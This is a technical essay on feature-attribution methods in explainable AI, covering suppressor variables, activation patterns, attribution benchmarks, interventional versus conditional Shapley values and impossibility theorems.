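Before removing brain tissue, a surgeon needs to know which areas support functions such as speech or movement. Suppose she has a classifier that tells two mental states apart from brain recordings, and she looks for the measurement channels with large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a channel that records the relevant activity may have a small weight, while one that records none of it may have a large weight because the classifier uses it to subtract noise, such as the heartbeat, from other channels. If she relied on the weights, she could cut tissue that the function depends on and spare tissue unrelated to it. The same weights would work well in a paralysed patient's brain-computer interface, because the interface only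 has to decode the mental state accurately.

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and their colleagues have since extended this warning from brain imaging to attribution methods in general. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. On this view, a suppressor is not important, however much the model relies on it.

### Two channels and the activation pattern

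Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two channels and two classes. Channel 1 averages +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. In their sample, channel 1 correlates with the class at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04 (the true correlation is zero). Yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Noise that raises channel 1 tends to lower channel 2, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise, and the combined output correlates with the class at 0.92.

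The reversal affects only raw weights. If the classes are equally common, channel 1 has a total variance of 1.5² + 1.02 = 3.27 and a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 0.39 for channel 2. Multiplying each weight by the channel's standard deviation gives about 1.81 for channel 1 and 0.77 for channel 2, so interventional Shapley values rank the channels in the same order as the correlations. Channel 2 still gets over 40% as much importance as channel 1, though it contains no information about the class.

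The problem also arises with measurements from different times. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity before and after it. The classifier may put large weights on both intervals, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the earlier activity contains information about the response.

Their remedy is to turn the model around. A classifier is a backward model, which estimates a signal from the recordings. A forward model describes how strongly the signal appears in each recording. Let $f = w^\top X$ be the classifier's output, with all variables centred on zero, and look for a vector $a$ such that

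$$X = a\,f + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, f) = 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $f$ and averaging gives $\mathrm{Cov}(X, f) = a\,\sigma_f^2$. The left side is $\Sigma w$, as in the covariance identity, so

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\sigma_f^2}$$

This vector, called the activation pattern, lists the marginal covariance between each feature and the prediction, divided by a common factor. In the two-channel example, $\Sigma w$ is $(3.27 - 0.60,\; -0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67,\; 0)$, so channel 2's entry in the pattern is zero.

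A ranking by covariance can still differ from a ranking by correlation, because $a_j = r_j\,\sigma_j/\sigma_f$. In the four-feature example, the pattern is 0.8 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$, 0.4 for $X_3$ and 0.8 for $X_4$. $X_1$ moves from third place to joint first, because the disturbance it contains lowers its correlation but not its covariance. Ranking by covariance makes sense for brain recordings, where every channel has the same unit. In a table with age and income, however, recording age in months instead of years would multiply age's entry in the pattern by twelve. An analyst would have to standardise the features first, which turns the pattern back into the marginal correlation.

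### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn the requirement into a formal test of attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if a significantly non-zero score $e_j$ for a feature always indicates that the feature and the target are dependent:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

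Any statistical dependence counts as an association, so a feature with a U-shaped effect on the target qualifies even if its correlation with the target is zero. A feature must be associated with the target to receive a nonzero attribution, but an associated feature may receive zero. A method that gave zero to every feature would therefore meet the requirement.

In the four-feature example, the property therefore rules out only the large attribution for $X_2$. It permits both the high score that correlation gives the unused proxy $X_4$ and the zero that SHAP gives it. It also does not determine the order of $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. The argument supports correlation over attribution for suppressors, but not for proxies.

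The argument for requiring a statistical association is that attributions to features without one can mislead people. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease with a reliable blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, so sex receives a substantial attribution. A clinician may then conclude that sex is a risk factor, and an expert who knows that it isn't might reject a sound model.

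*Explainable AI needs formalization* applies the same reasoning to scientific discovery and to the choice of treatments. A researcher who investigates a suppressor as a possible cause is studying something unrelated to the disease, and a treatment that changes a suppressor will not change the outcome. The paper argues that these uses assume the association property. The argument is strong whenever the reader wants to learn about the target. An association alone would not justify a treatment, but the lack of one is a good reason to investigate other features instead, at least when features do not interact.

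### Which methods give a suppressor credit

Wilming and colleagues calculated what common methods return for a suppressor in a small classification problem. The class $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature $X_1$ is the class plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $X_2$ is noise alone with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises correlate at $c$. The best classifier has the weights

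$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weight vector to length 1. In the table, $h(x_1)$ is the noise one would expect in $X_1$ after seeing its value.

| Method | Score of the suppressor $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | $-\alpha c\, s_1/s_2$ |
| LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near one case | Roughly proportional to the weight |
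| Interventional Shapley value | $-\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ |
| Conditional Shapley value | $\tfrac12\alpha c^2 h(x_1) - \tfrac12\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ |
| Permutation importance | $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Pixel flipping, here setting the weight to zero | $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
| FIRM, the standard deviation of $E[f(X) \mid X_j]$ | 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles $x_2$, replacing it with an independent draw $x_2'$. This changes the output by $w_2(x_2' - x_2)$, which has variance $2w_2^2s_2^2$. $X_2$ is uncorrelated with both the class and the model's output, so it is also uncorrelated with the model's error. The mean squared error therefore rises by exactly that variance, so the permutation importance of $x_2$ is $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. The informative feature's importance is larger by $2\alpha$, so permutation importance always ranks it first.

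For example, let $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$. The informative feature then has a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor has a slightly larger one in magnitude, −0.71. Permutation importance is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor, and the standard deviations of their interventional Shapley values are 0.94 and 0.50. As in the two-channel example, both methods rank the two features correctly but give the suppressor a substantial share.

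Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, even though they account for correlations between features. Knowing $X_2$ alone leaves the expected output unchanged, so its contribution is zero when it comes first. Adding $X_2$ after $X_1$ shows how much of $X_1$ is noise and changes the expected output, so the average contribution of $X_2$ is not zero.

One Shapley variant does give the suppressor zero. Its value function sums $w_j r_j$ over the known features, where $r_j$ is the feature's correlation with the target and the features are standardised. Each feature always contributes its own product, so the result is a form of Pratt's product measure and can give the same awkward negative shares. Retraining the model on every subset of features and using the explained variance $R^2$ instead gives the suppressor credit again. In the four-feature example, adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ raised $R^2$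 from 16% to 80%, which gives Shapley values of 48 percentage points for $X_1$ and 32 for $X_2$.

Two formulas in the paper need correcting, but both scores remain non-zero, so the conclusion doesn't change. The paper gives the suppressor a negative score when the model is retrained because it fixes the length of the weight vector. In a refitted regression, $R^2$ cannot fall when a feature is added. For integrated gradients, the paper prints a difference of squares, but the correct expression for a linear model is $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$.

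Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor because that change includes both features.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested whether these differences persist in larger problems. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined the brightness of two blobs on the left side of the image. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, overlapping one of the blobs. Correlated noise affected every pixel. They trained linear classifiers and counted a pixel as truly important if the class influenced it.

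They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A random ranking scores 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP did moderately well. FIRM, the activation pattern, and the pattern's two extensions to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1. Permutation importance gave less weight to the blob in the lower left, which contained only signal, than to the one in the upper right, which contained only distractor and noise.

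The benchmark defines importance by association with the class, which the activation pattern estimates directly, so the pattern's near-perfect scores don't show that it is the right measure of importance. The experiment does show that other methods can be bad at detecting this association. A reader who used LIME to find the pixels related to the class would do little better than chance.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to nonlinear problems. They hid T- and L-shaped Tetris blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images and trained three kinds of model to classify the images. One task was linear. In the others, the shapes multiplied the background, moved and rotated, or determined the class only through the combination of their signs. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In smoothed noise, pixels next to a shape share noise with pixels inside it,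 so they can act as suppressors.

The team compared 16 attribution methods with simple baselines. One metric was the share of total importance that fell on the correct pixels, and many methods scored 0.5 or less. Spreading importance evenly would score far lower than 0.5 in the tasks with fixed shapes, because the shapes cover about an eighth of the image before blurring. More troubling, an edge-detection filter that does not use the model outperformed nearly every attribution method on the moving shapes and on the sign combinations when the background was smoothed noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, but their advantage did not carry over to most of the nonlinear ones.

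Scores mostly fell when smoothed noise replaced independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, but some of the decline may come from fainter shapes. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models were accurate enough, and in three of the four tasks they used weaker shapes with smoothed noise. For moving shapes, the signal's share of the mixture fell from 0.575 to 0.375.

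### Extending the pattern to nonlinear models

The activation pattern is a single covariance per feature, so it suits linear models best. The group published two extensions in 2025. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatternGAM for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve $f_i(x_i)$ for each feature and sometimes terms for pairs. In these models, a suppressor's curve may slope steeply even though the feature is unrelated to the target. This can mislead people, who often treat the models as self-explanatory because they can plot each curve.

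PatternGAM starts from the covariance between a feature's curve and the model's total $F$, before any conversion to a probability:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i(X_i),\, F)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

In a linear model, the curve is $w_iX_i$, so this formula also reduces to Pratt's product measure. Because the scale of the curves affects these values, the method then fits a one-variable logistic regression to each curve and plots the rescaled curve, $b_i f_i(x_i) + d_i$. Rescaling flattens a suppressor's curve and flips a curve with a reversed sign. A feature that the model ignores stays at zero, because any multiple of a flat curve is flat.

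Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods on the XAI-TRIS images. In slides for *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) also apply the method to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. They find that one feature predicts death by itself but the model does not use it, another is a suppressor, and the model uses a third in the opposite direction to its association with death. These match the unused proxy, suppressor and sign reversal in the previous section, so all three patterns occur in one real dataset.

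*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that handles models that are not additive. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as the one LIME produces. It then computes each feature's covariance with the approximation's output, giving nearby training cases more weight. The result is an activation pattern for that case's neighbourhood.

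In one example, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The model recovers the product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its slopes in the three features always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so $x_3$ usually has a non-zero slope. But the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear approximation is $\sigma_d^2(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$, which is zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any local weighting that depends only on distance, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a small neighbourhood, the weighting changes the covariances and makes the features look almost uncorrelated. PatternLocal then returns slopes close to the original ones, and the suppressor's score is partly restored. Getting the exact zero therefore requires a wide neighbourhood, which makes the linear approximation worse.

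On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on sign combinations and moving shapes, except that edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. The team tuned every method's settings against the known answers on separate validation images, which makes the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no known answers to tune on. PatternLocal also needs training data near the case it explains, and images that line up, as medical scans often do.

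Whitening instead transforms the features to be uncorrelated before training. In a linear model, the conflict disappears whenever the features are uncorrelated. *The Effect of Whitening on Explanation Performance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Benedict Clark and three co-authors, examines this method. However, each whitened feature is a mixture of the originals. In the two-channel example, standard symmetric whitening raises channel 2's correlation with the class from 0 to 0.33, because the new channel 2 contains some of channel 1. We can therefore learn little about the original channel 2 from an attribution to the new one.

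### Watermarks and visual salience

Attributions can depart from what a model has learned for reasons other than suppressors. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. The networks in the first setting learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

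The researchers then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had been related to the class during training explained at most 3%. The attributions highlighted the watermark even for networks trained only on images without watermarks.

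This can happen with integrated gradients, one of the five methods. Its scores grow with the input's distance from a reference input, so if the reference is a black image, a bright watermark can raise the score even if the model's gradients stay the same. Consistent with this, watermarks received substantially less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers.

The result weakens a common argument for attributions, that a highlighted watermark proves the model has learned to rely on it. It also complicates the case against suppressors. In the second setting, the watermark could act as a suppressor, but this affected its score much less than its visibility did. The study covers images and averages of absolute scores, so it is weaker evidence about SHAP values for tabular data, where features have no edges or brightness.

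### Whether a suppressor drives the prediction

An obvious objection is that the model uses the suppressor, since changing $X_2$ in the four-feature example, with the other inputs fixed, changes every prediction. Calling its attribution a false positive judges it by whether $X_2$ is related to the target, not by whether the model uses it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues make this distinction in their own two-feature example, where they list both features as influential in the model but only one as related to the target. Their benchmark then scores methods on whether they identify features related to the target, although the methods are mostly designed to identify features that influence the model.

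Haufe and colleagues reply in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is unclear what "using" a feature means. They take $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ independent of the target $Y$, and a model that outputs $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. If $X_2$ rises in the real world, $X_1$ falls by the same amount and the prediction does not change. The model includes $X_2$ so that its output will not depend on it. A hiring model might likewise include an applicant's sex to correct a test score for a sex difference unrelated to job performance. A high attribution for sex would not show that the model favours men or women.

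This reply shows that the objection depends on the kind of change considered. If $X_2$ changes in the world, other features may change with it. If someone edits only the input's $X_2$ entry, the prediction changes, and sometimes that is the relevant test. A developer who wants to delete a column needs to know that the model will fail without it, and an applicant whose sex is recorded wrongly will get a different score. The paper accepts much of this. It says regulators, physicians and developers need different explanations, and gives the example of a developer who wants to remove unused features.

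The association property is harder to apply to faulty models. Suppose the target is $X_1$, but an overfitted model outputs $X_1 + 0.3N$, where $N$ is a column of random numbers independent of the target. The property would count any importance given to $N$ as an error, but a developer looking for faults would want to know that the model uses $N$. The activation pattern does give $N$ importance, because $N$ has a non-zero covariance with the prediction, so the pattern violates the property it was meant to satisfy. Association with the prediction matches association with the target only when the model is good enough for its predictions to have the same associations as the target. Gjølbye and colleagues compute covariances with the model's approximated output because using the true labels would explain the task instead of the model.

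A suppressor therefore drives the model's output but not the target. Calling it a "false positive" is fair when a reader takes the attribution as evidence about the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues assume that people typically do this, but they don't test the assumption. The criticism would be much weaker if readers took attributions to describe only the model.

### Features that matter only in combination

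Interactions pose a deeper problem, because a feature can be necessary for predicting the target without being associated with it. When the target is the product of two independent ±1 features, the association property forbids giving importance to either feature, even though the two together determine the target. One use that *Explainable AI needs formalization* itself describes is discovering diseases that depend on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors, and a method that obeyed the property could miss those factors.

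The group's own benchmarks depart from the property here. In the XAI-TRIS task with sign combinations, the class depends on whether the T and the L have the same sign. Each pixel is equally likely to be brightened or darkened in both classes, so no pixel alone is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes' pixels as important, because their definition also includes features associated with the target "by construction". They describe this as equivalent to the earlier definition for that task, but the earlier definition would make every pixel unimportant. PatternLocal's example also rightly gives importance to $x_1$ and $x_2$, though neither is associated with the class by itself.

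The requirement could instead be that a feature is associated with the target once other features are known. This would count both ±1 features as important, but also the suppressors that the original requirement excludes. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor is associated with the target once the feature it corrects is known, which is why it improves predictions.

Statistical rules cannot always distinguish a feature that causes the target from one that only records a disturbance. Let the target $Y$ and a disturbance $D$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a model receive $X_1 = YD$ and $X_2 = D$. Here $X_2$ only records the disturbance, but the model can use it to recover the target as $X_1X_2$. Now suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead independent causes, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, that jointly produce $Y = X_1X_2$. The three variables have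 the same joint distribution in both cases, yet intervening to flip $X_2$ would leave the target unchanged in the first case and reverse it in the second. Telling the cases apart requires knowledge of how the data arose, which Martin and Haufe add in cc-Shapley.

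## The case for describing the function the model computes

In both cases the model is the same function, $f(X) = X_1X_2$, and flipping the sign of the number it receives as $X_2$ flips the sign of the prediction. An analyst who asks only how the output responds to the inputs therefore doesn't need to know how the data arose.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats a model's inputs as the causes of its output. A feature's role is then what happens to the output when someone sets that input to a value and leaves the others unchanged. On this view, a suppressor deserves credit because changing it changes the model's output.

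### Setting an input instead of observing it

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real property of a person or object, $\tilde X_j$, from the number $X_j$ that the model receives. Normally the two match. Overwriting the number breaks the match but leaves every real property, and so every other input, as it was. The remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, which gives

$$E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = v_{\text{int}}(S)$$

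The $do$ symbol, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks values that someone sets rather than observes. The formula holds regardless of what causes what among the real properties, whether income affects health, health affects income, or something else affects both.

Suppose that, in the delivery example from the first section, rain and rush hour tend to coincide. A dispatcher who sees rain should then think rush hour is more likely, and the conditional value function includes that inference. If the dispatcher instead types "rain" into the system on a dry afternoon, the predicted delivery time changes but the time of day doesn't. The interventional value function describes this kind of change.

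The inputs left unset stay correlated with one another, but some methods draw each of them separately, which can change the result. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of an output $X_1X_2$ whose two features are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The output averages 1/2 in the data but 1/4 if the features are drawn separately, so the attributions for the same prediction add up to a different total.

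### An exact copy and the Dummy axiom

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the choice of value function with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_2$ always equals $X_1$.

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The two columns differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. Observing $X_2$ reveals $X_1$ and therefore the output, but setting $X_2$ gives no information about either. Under the conditional rule, $X_2$ contributes $x_1 - 1/2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, the same as that of $X_1$. Under the interventional rule, $X_2$ contributes nothing in either order, so its attribution is 0 and $X_1$ receives the full $x_1 - 1/2$. Like the conditional rule, marginal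 correlation scores the two features equally here, because each has a correlation of 1 with the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi turn the intuition behind this example into a requirement. A feature $i$ is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are:

$$f(x_i, x_{N\setminus i}) = f(x'_i, x_{N\setminus i}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\, x'_i,\, x_{N\setminus i}$$

The Dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the model's function does not depend on. Interventional Shapley values satisfy it, because adding such a feature to the known features never changes $v_{\text{int}}$. Conditional values can violate it by assigning nonzero attribution to an unused copy of a feature the model uses.

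Shapley's original theory has an axiom of the same name, but it applies to the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$, and conditional Shapley values satisfy it. People often justify SHAP on the grounds that the Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms, but that is no reason to choose one $v$ over another.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe how conditional values could mislead a fairness audit. Suppose a model is not allowed to use some feature and does not use it. Conditional values may still give that feature a sizeable attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet the conditional values of the other seven were not zero.

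Conditional attributions can also fall as a feature rises, even when raising that feature always raises the output. Let $f = 100x + y$, and let the data contain the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. With $x = 1$, the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from about +16 when $y = 0$ to about −8 when $y = 1$, because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$ in these data. The interventional attribution rises from −0.67 to +0.33.

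Janzing and colleagues add simulations with linear models, in which interventional values had much smaller errors than conditional ones. These simulations are weak evidence because they define the true attribution as $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the interventional Shapley value itself.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound. For a linear model with two standardised features that correlate at $\rho$, the conditional attribution of the first is

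$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2x_1 - w_1x_2)$$

Even if $w_1 = 0$, $\phi_1$ is still $\rho w_2x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that assuming $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then assuming the reverse, and averaging the two answers gives the same numbers. The objection is decisive if a reader takes $\phi_1$ as the effect of setting $X_1$, but it doesn't apply if the reader wants to know what the value of $X_1$ reveals about the output, because that isn't a causal question.

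### Changing a loan decision

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested whether interventional or conditional Shapley values would help more. They trained a logistic regression to predict default using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, then ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten of the applicant's features, one after another, with their averages in the data, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after every replacement.

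Replacing features in the order of the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking. Conditional values give some credit to features that the model ignores but that correlate with the ones it uses, and replacing an ignored feature doesn't change the prediction.

The design of the test guarantees that the interventional ranking wins. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so replacing $x_j$ with its average $\mu_j$ changes them by $-w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is exactly minus the feature's interventional Shapley value. If the features are replaced in order from the largest positive value down, no other order can lower the log odds more after any given number of replacements. Chen and colleagues note that the interventional ranking picks the features whose replacement changes the output most. The experiment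 therefore measures how much an applicant would lose by following conditional values. It gives no independent evidence that the interventional definition is right. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it is right in general, and they also report an experiment on gene data that favours conditional values.

The test also covers only part of the applicant's problem. Lowering the model's estimate of the risk need not lower the risk itself, and the test treats every feature as changeable, including age. For unchangeable features, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference person who has the same values for them. Those features then receive zero attribution, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

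### Inputs that cannot occur

Setting one input while leaving the others alone can create the impossible rows that Mase and colleagues object to. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with two independent standard normal features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third built as their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. For the case $(1, 2, 2)$, the software finds the interventional value of knowing $X_1$ and $X_2$ by keeping 1 and 2 and drawing $X_3$ from its overall distribution. It might draw −0.5 and run the model on $(1, 2, -0.5)$, which is impossible because $1 \times 2$ is not $-0.5$. The training data contained nothing like this input, yet the model's output for it affects the explanation.

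The effect can be arbitrarily large. The three models below return the same prediction for every possible input, including 2 for $(1, 2, 2)$, but their interventional Shapley values are almost entirely different.

| Model | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $11x_3 - 10x_1x_2$ | −10 | −10 | 22 |

No test on real data could distinguish these models, so the attributions an analyst gets depend on which formula training happened to produce. The gap can also be exploited deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and others built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones SHAP generates, so the attributions made the models look fair.

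Permutation importance has the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They tested the effect in a simulation where the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. Permutation importance ranked all ten features correctly for linear models. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models extrapolated correctly to regions without data. A forest predicts there by averaging training cases that may be far away, so shuffling one of the pair changes its output too much.

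These importance scores still describe the forest correctly, because its output does change that much at those inputs. But the forest never receives such inputs in use. Whether this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. A security team worried about typing errors or forged applications has good reason to study combinations that never occur in accurate data, but a scientist who reads the scores as a guide to the data will be misled.

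### Replies to the objection

Rozenfeld treats impossible inputs, such as a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence, as a practical problem caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly. Hooker and Mentch's results only partly support this. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank of the correlated pair stayed at 5 or above even with 5,000 rows, although their weights in that version of the simulation imply a rank of 4. No amount of data will help if one feature is an exact function of others, as in the product example.

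The conflict would remain even with perfect estimation. In the exact-copy example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every real input, so a method that ignores impossible inputs must give both models the same attributions. The Dummy axiom requires zero for $X_2$ in the model $x_1$ and zero for $X_1$ in the model $x_2$, so both features would have to receive zero in both models. But the attributions must also add up to the difference between the prediction and its average, which is +1/2 or −1/2. No method can therefore satisfy the Dummy axiom, ignore impossible inputs and account for the whole prediction. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

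Several proposals look for a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still set the known inputs, but average only over results that fall in a region $Z$ of realistic cases:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr]$$

In practice, Taufiq and colleagues train a classifier to recognise realistic inputs and discard the rest. This protects the attributions against attacks like the one on SHAP, and they show that the attributions depend less on the feature distribution than conditional ones do. However, the restriction also makes the attributions violate the Dummy axiom. In the copy example, the only realistic inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so setting $X_2$ and discarding unrealistic results fixes $X_1$ as well. The unused copy therefore gets $x_1/2 - 1/4$, the same as its conditional value.

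In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues (2022) multiply the model's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs count for little. They weaken the Dummy axiom to match, requiring a value of zero only for features that affect neither the model nor the density. Taufiq and colleagues object that such values no longer explain the model. With two independent standard normal features and $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so $x_1$ gets zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

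Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extend the objection to SHAP and propose three restricted measures, which they report are much better at identifying the variables that generate the data. One transforms each feature to be normally distributed, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. If the transformed features are jointly normal, the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. A variant replaces the shuffled values with knockoffs, artificial features that mimic the originals. The error-shuffling measure captures only information that the other features lack, so two identical features would each score zero even if the model relied entirely on one of them.

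Their remaining measure is closer to Janzing and colleagues' view. It moves a feature only between the two ends of a narrow interval around its observed value, and averages the squared change in the output. An unused feature still scores zero, and the altered rows stay close to real ones. But the scores describe only the effects of small changes, and they don't divide up a prediction as Shapley values do.

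Researchers have not agreed on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard choice and leaves interventional ones aside, two years after Rozenfeld advised against using conditional values at all when features correlate. Sarpong and Commey treat the value function as an assumption that every study should report. This is sensible because a reader who sees only "SHAP values" can't tell whether the model uses a feature with a high score.

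### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a correct interventional value may fail to show how the output responds to a small change in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

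The theorem concerns a user who sees the attributions for one case $x$ and wants to know how the model behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and applies any rule at all to choose between them. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's chances of being right when one or the other is true, each taken for the worst model of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

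$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss also reaches 1. The result assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the range being studied, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

The proof builds models that behave differently near $x$ but receive the same attribution. One feature is enough to show how. Let it be uniform between −1 and 1, and take the case $x = 0$ with the models

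$$f_{\pm}(x) = \begin{cases} \mp 0.2 & x < -0.2 \\ \pm x & -0.2 \le x \le 0.2 \\ \pm 0.2 - 6.25\,(x - 0.2) & x > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at $x = 0$ and average −1 over the data, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of +1 in both. Yet a small increase in the feature raises $f_+$ and lowers $f_-$. The steep drop on the right, which is unrelated to behaviour near 0, determines the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for interventional SHAP and leave the conditional version to future work, but the two coincide with a single feature, so both fail on this example. Marginal correlation also fails, because it is negative for both models (−0.78 for $f_+$ and −0.87 for $f_-$) even though $f_+$ increases near 0.

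So a positive attribution doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but the values alone can't support that conclusion.

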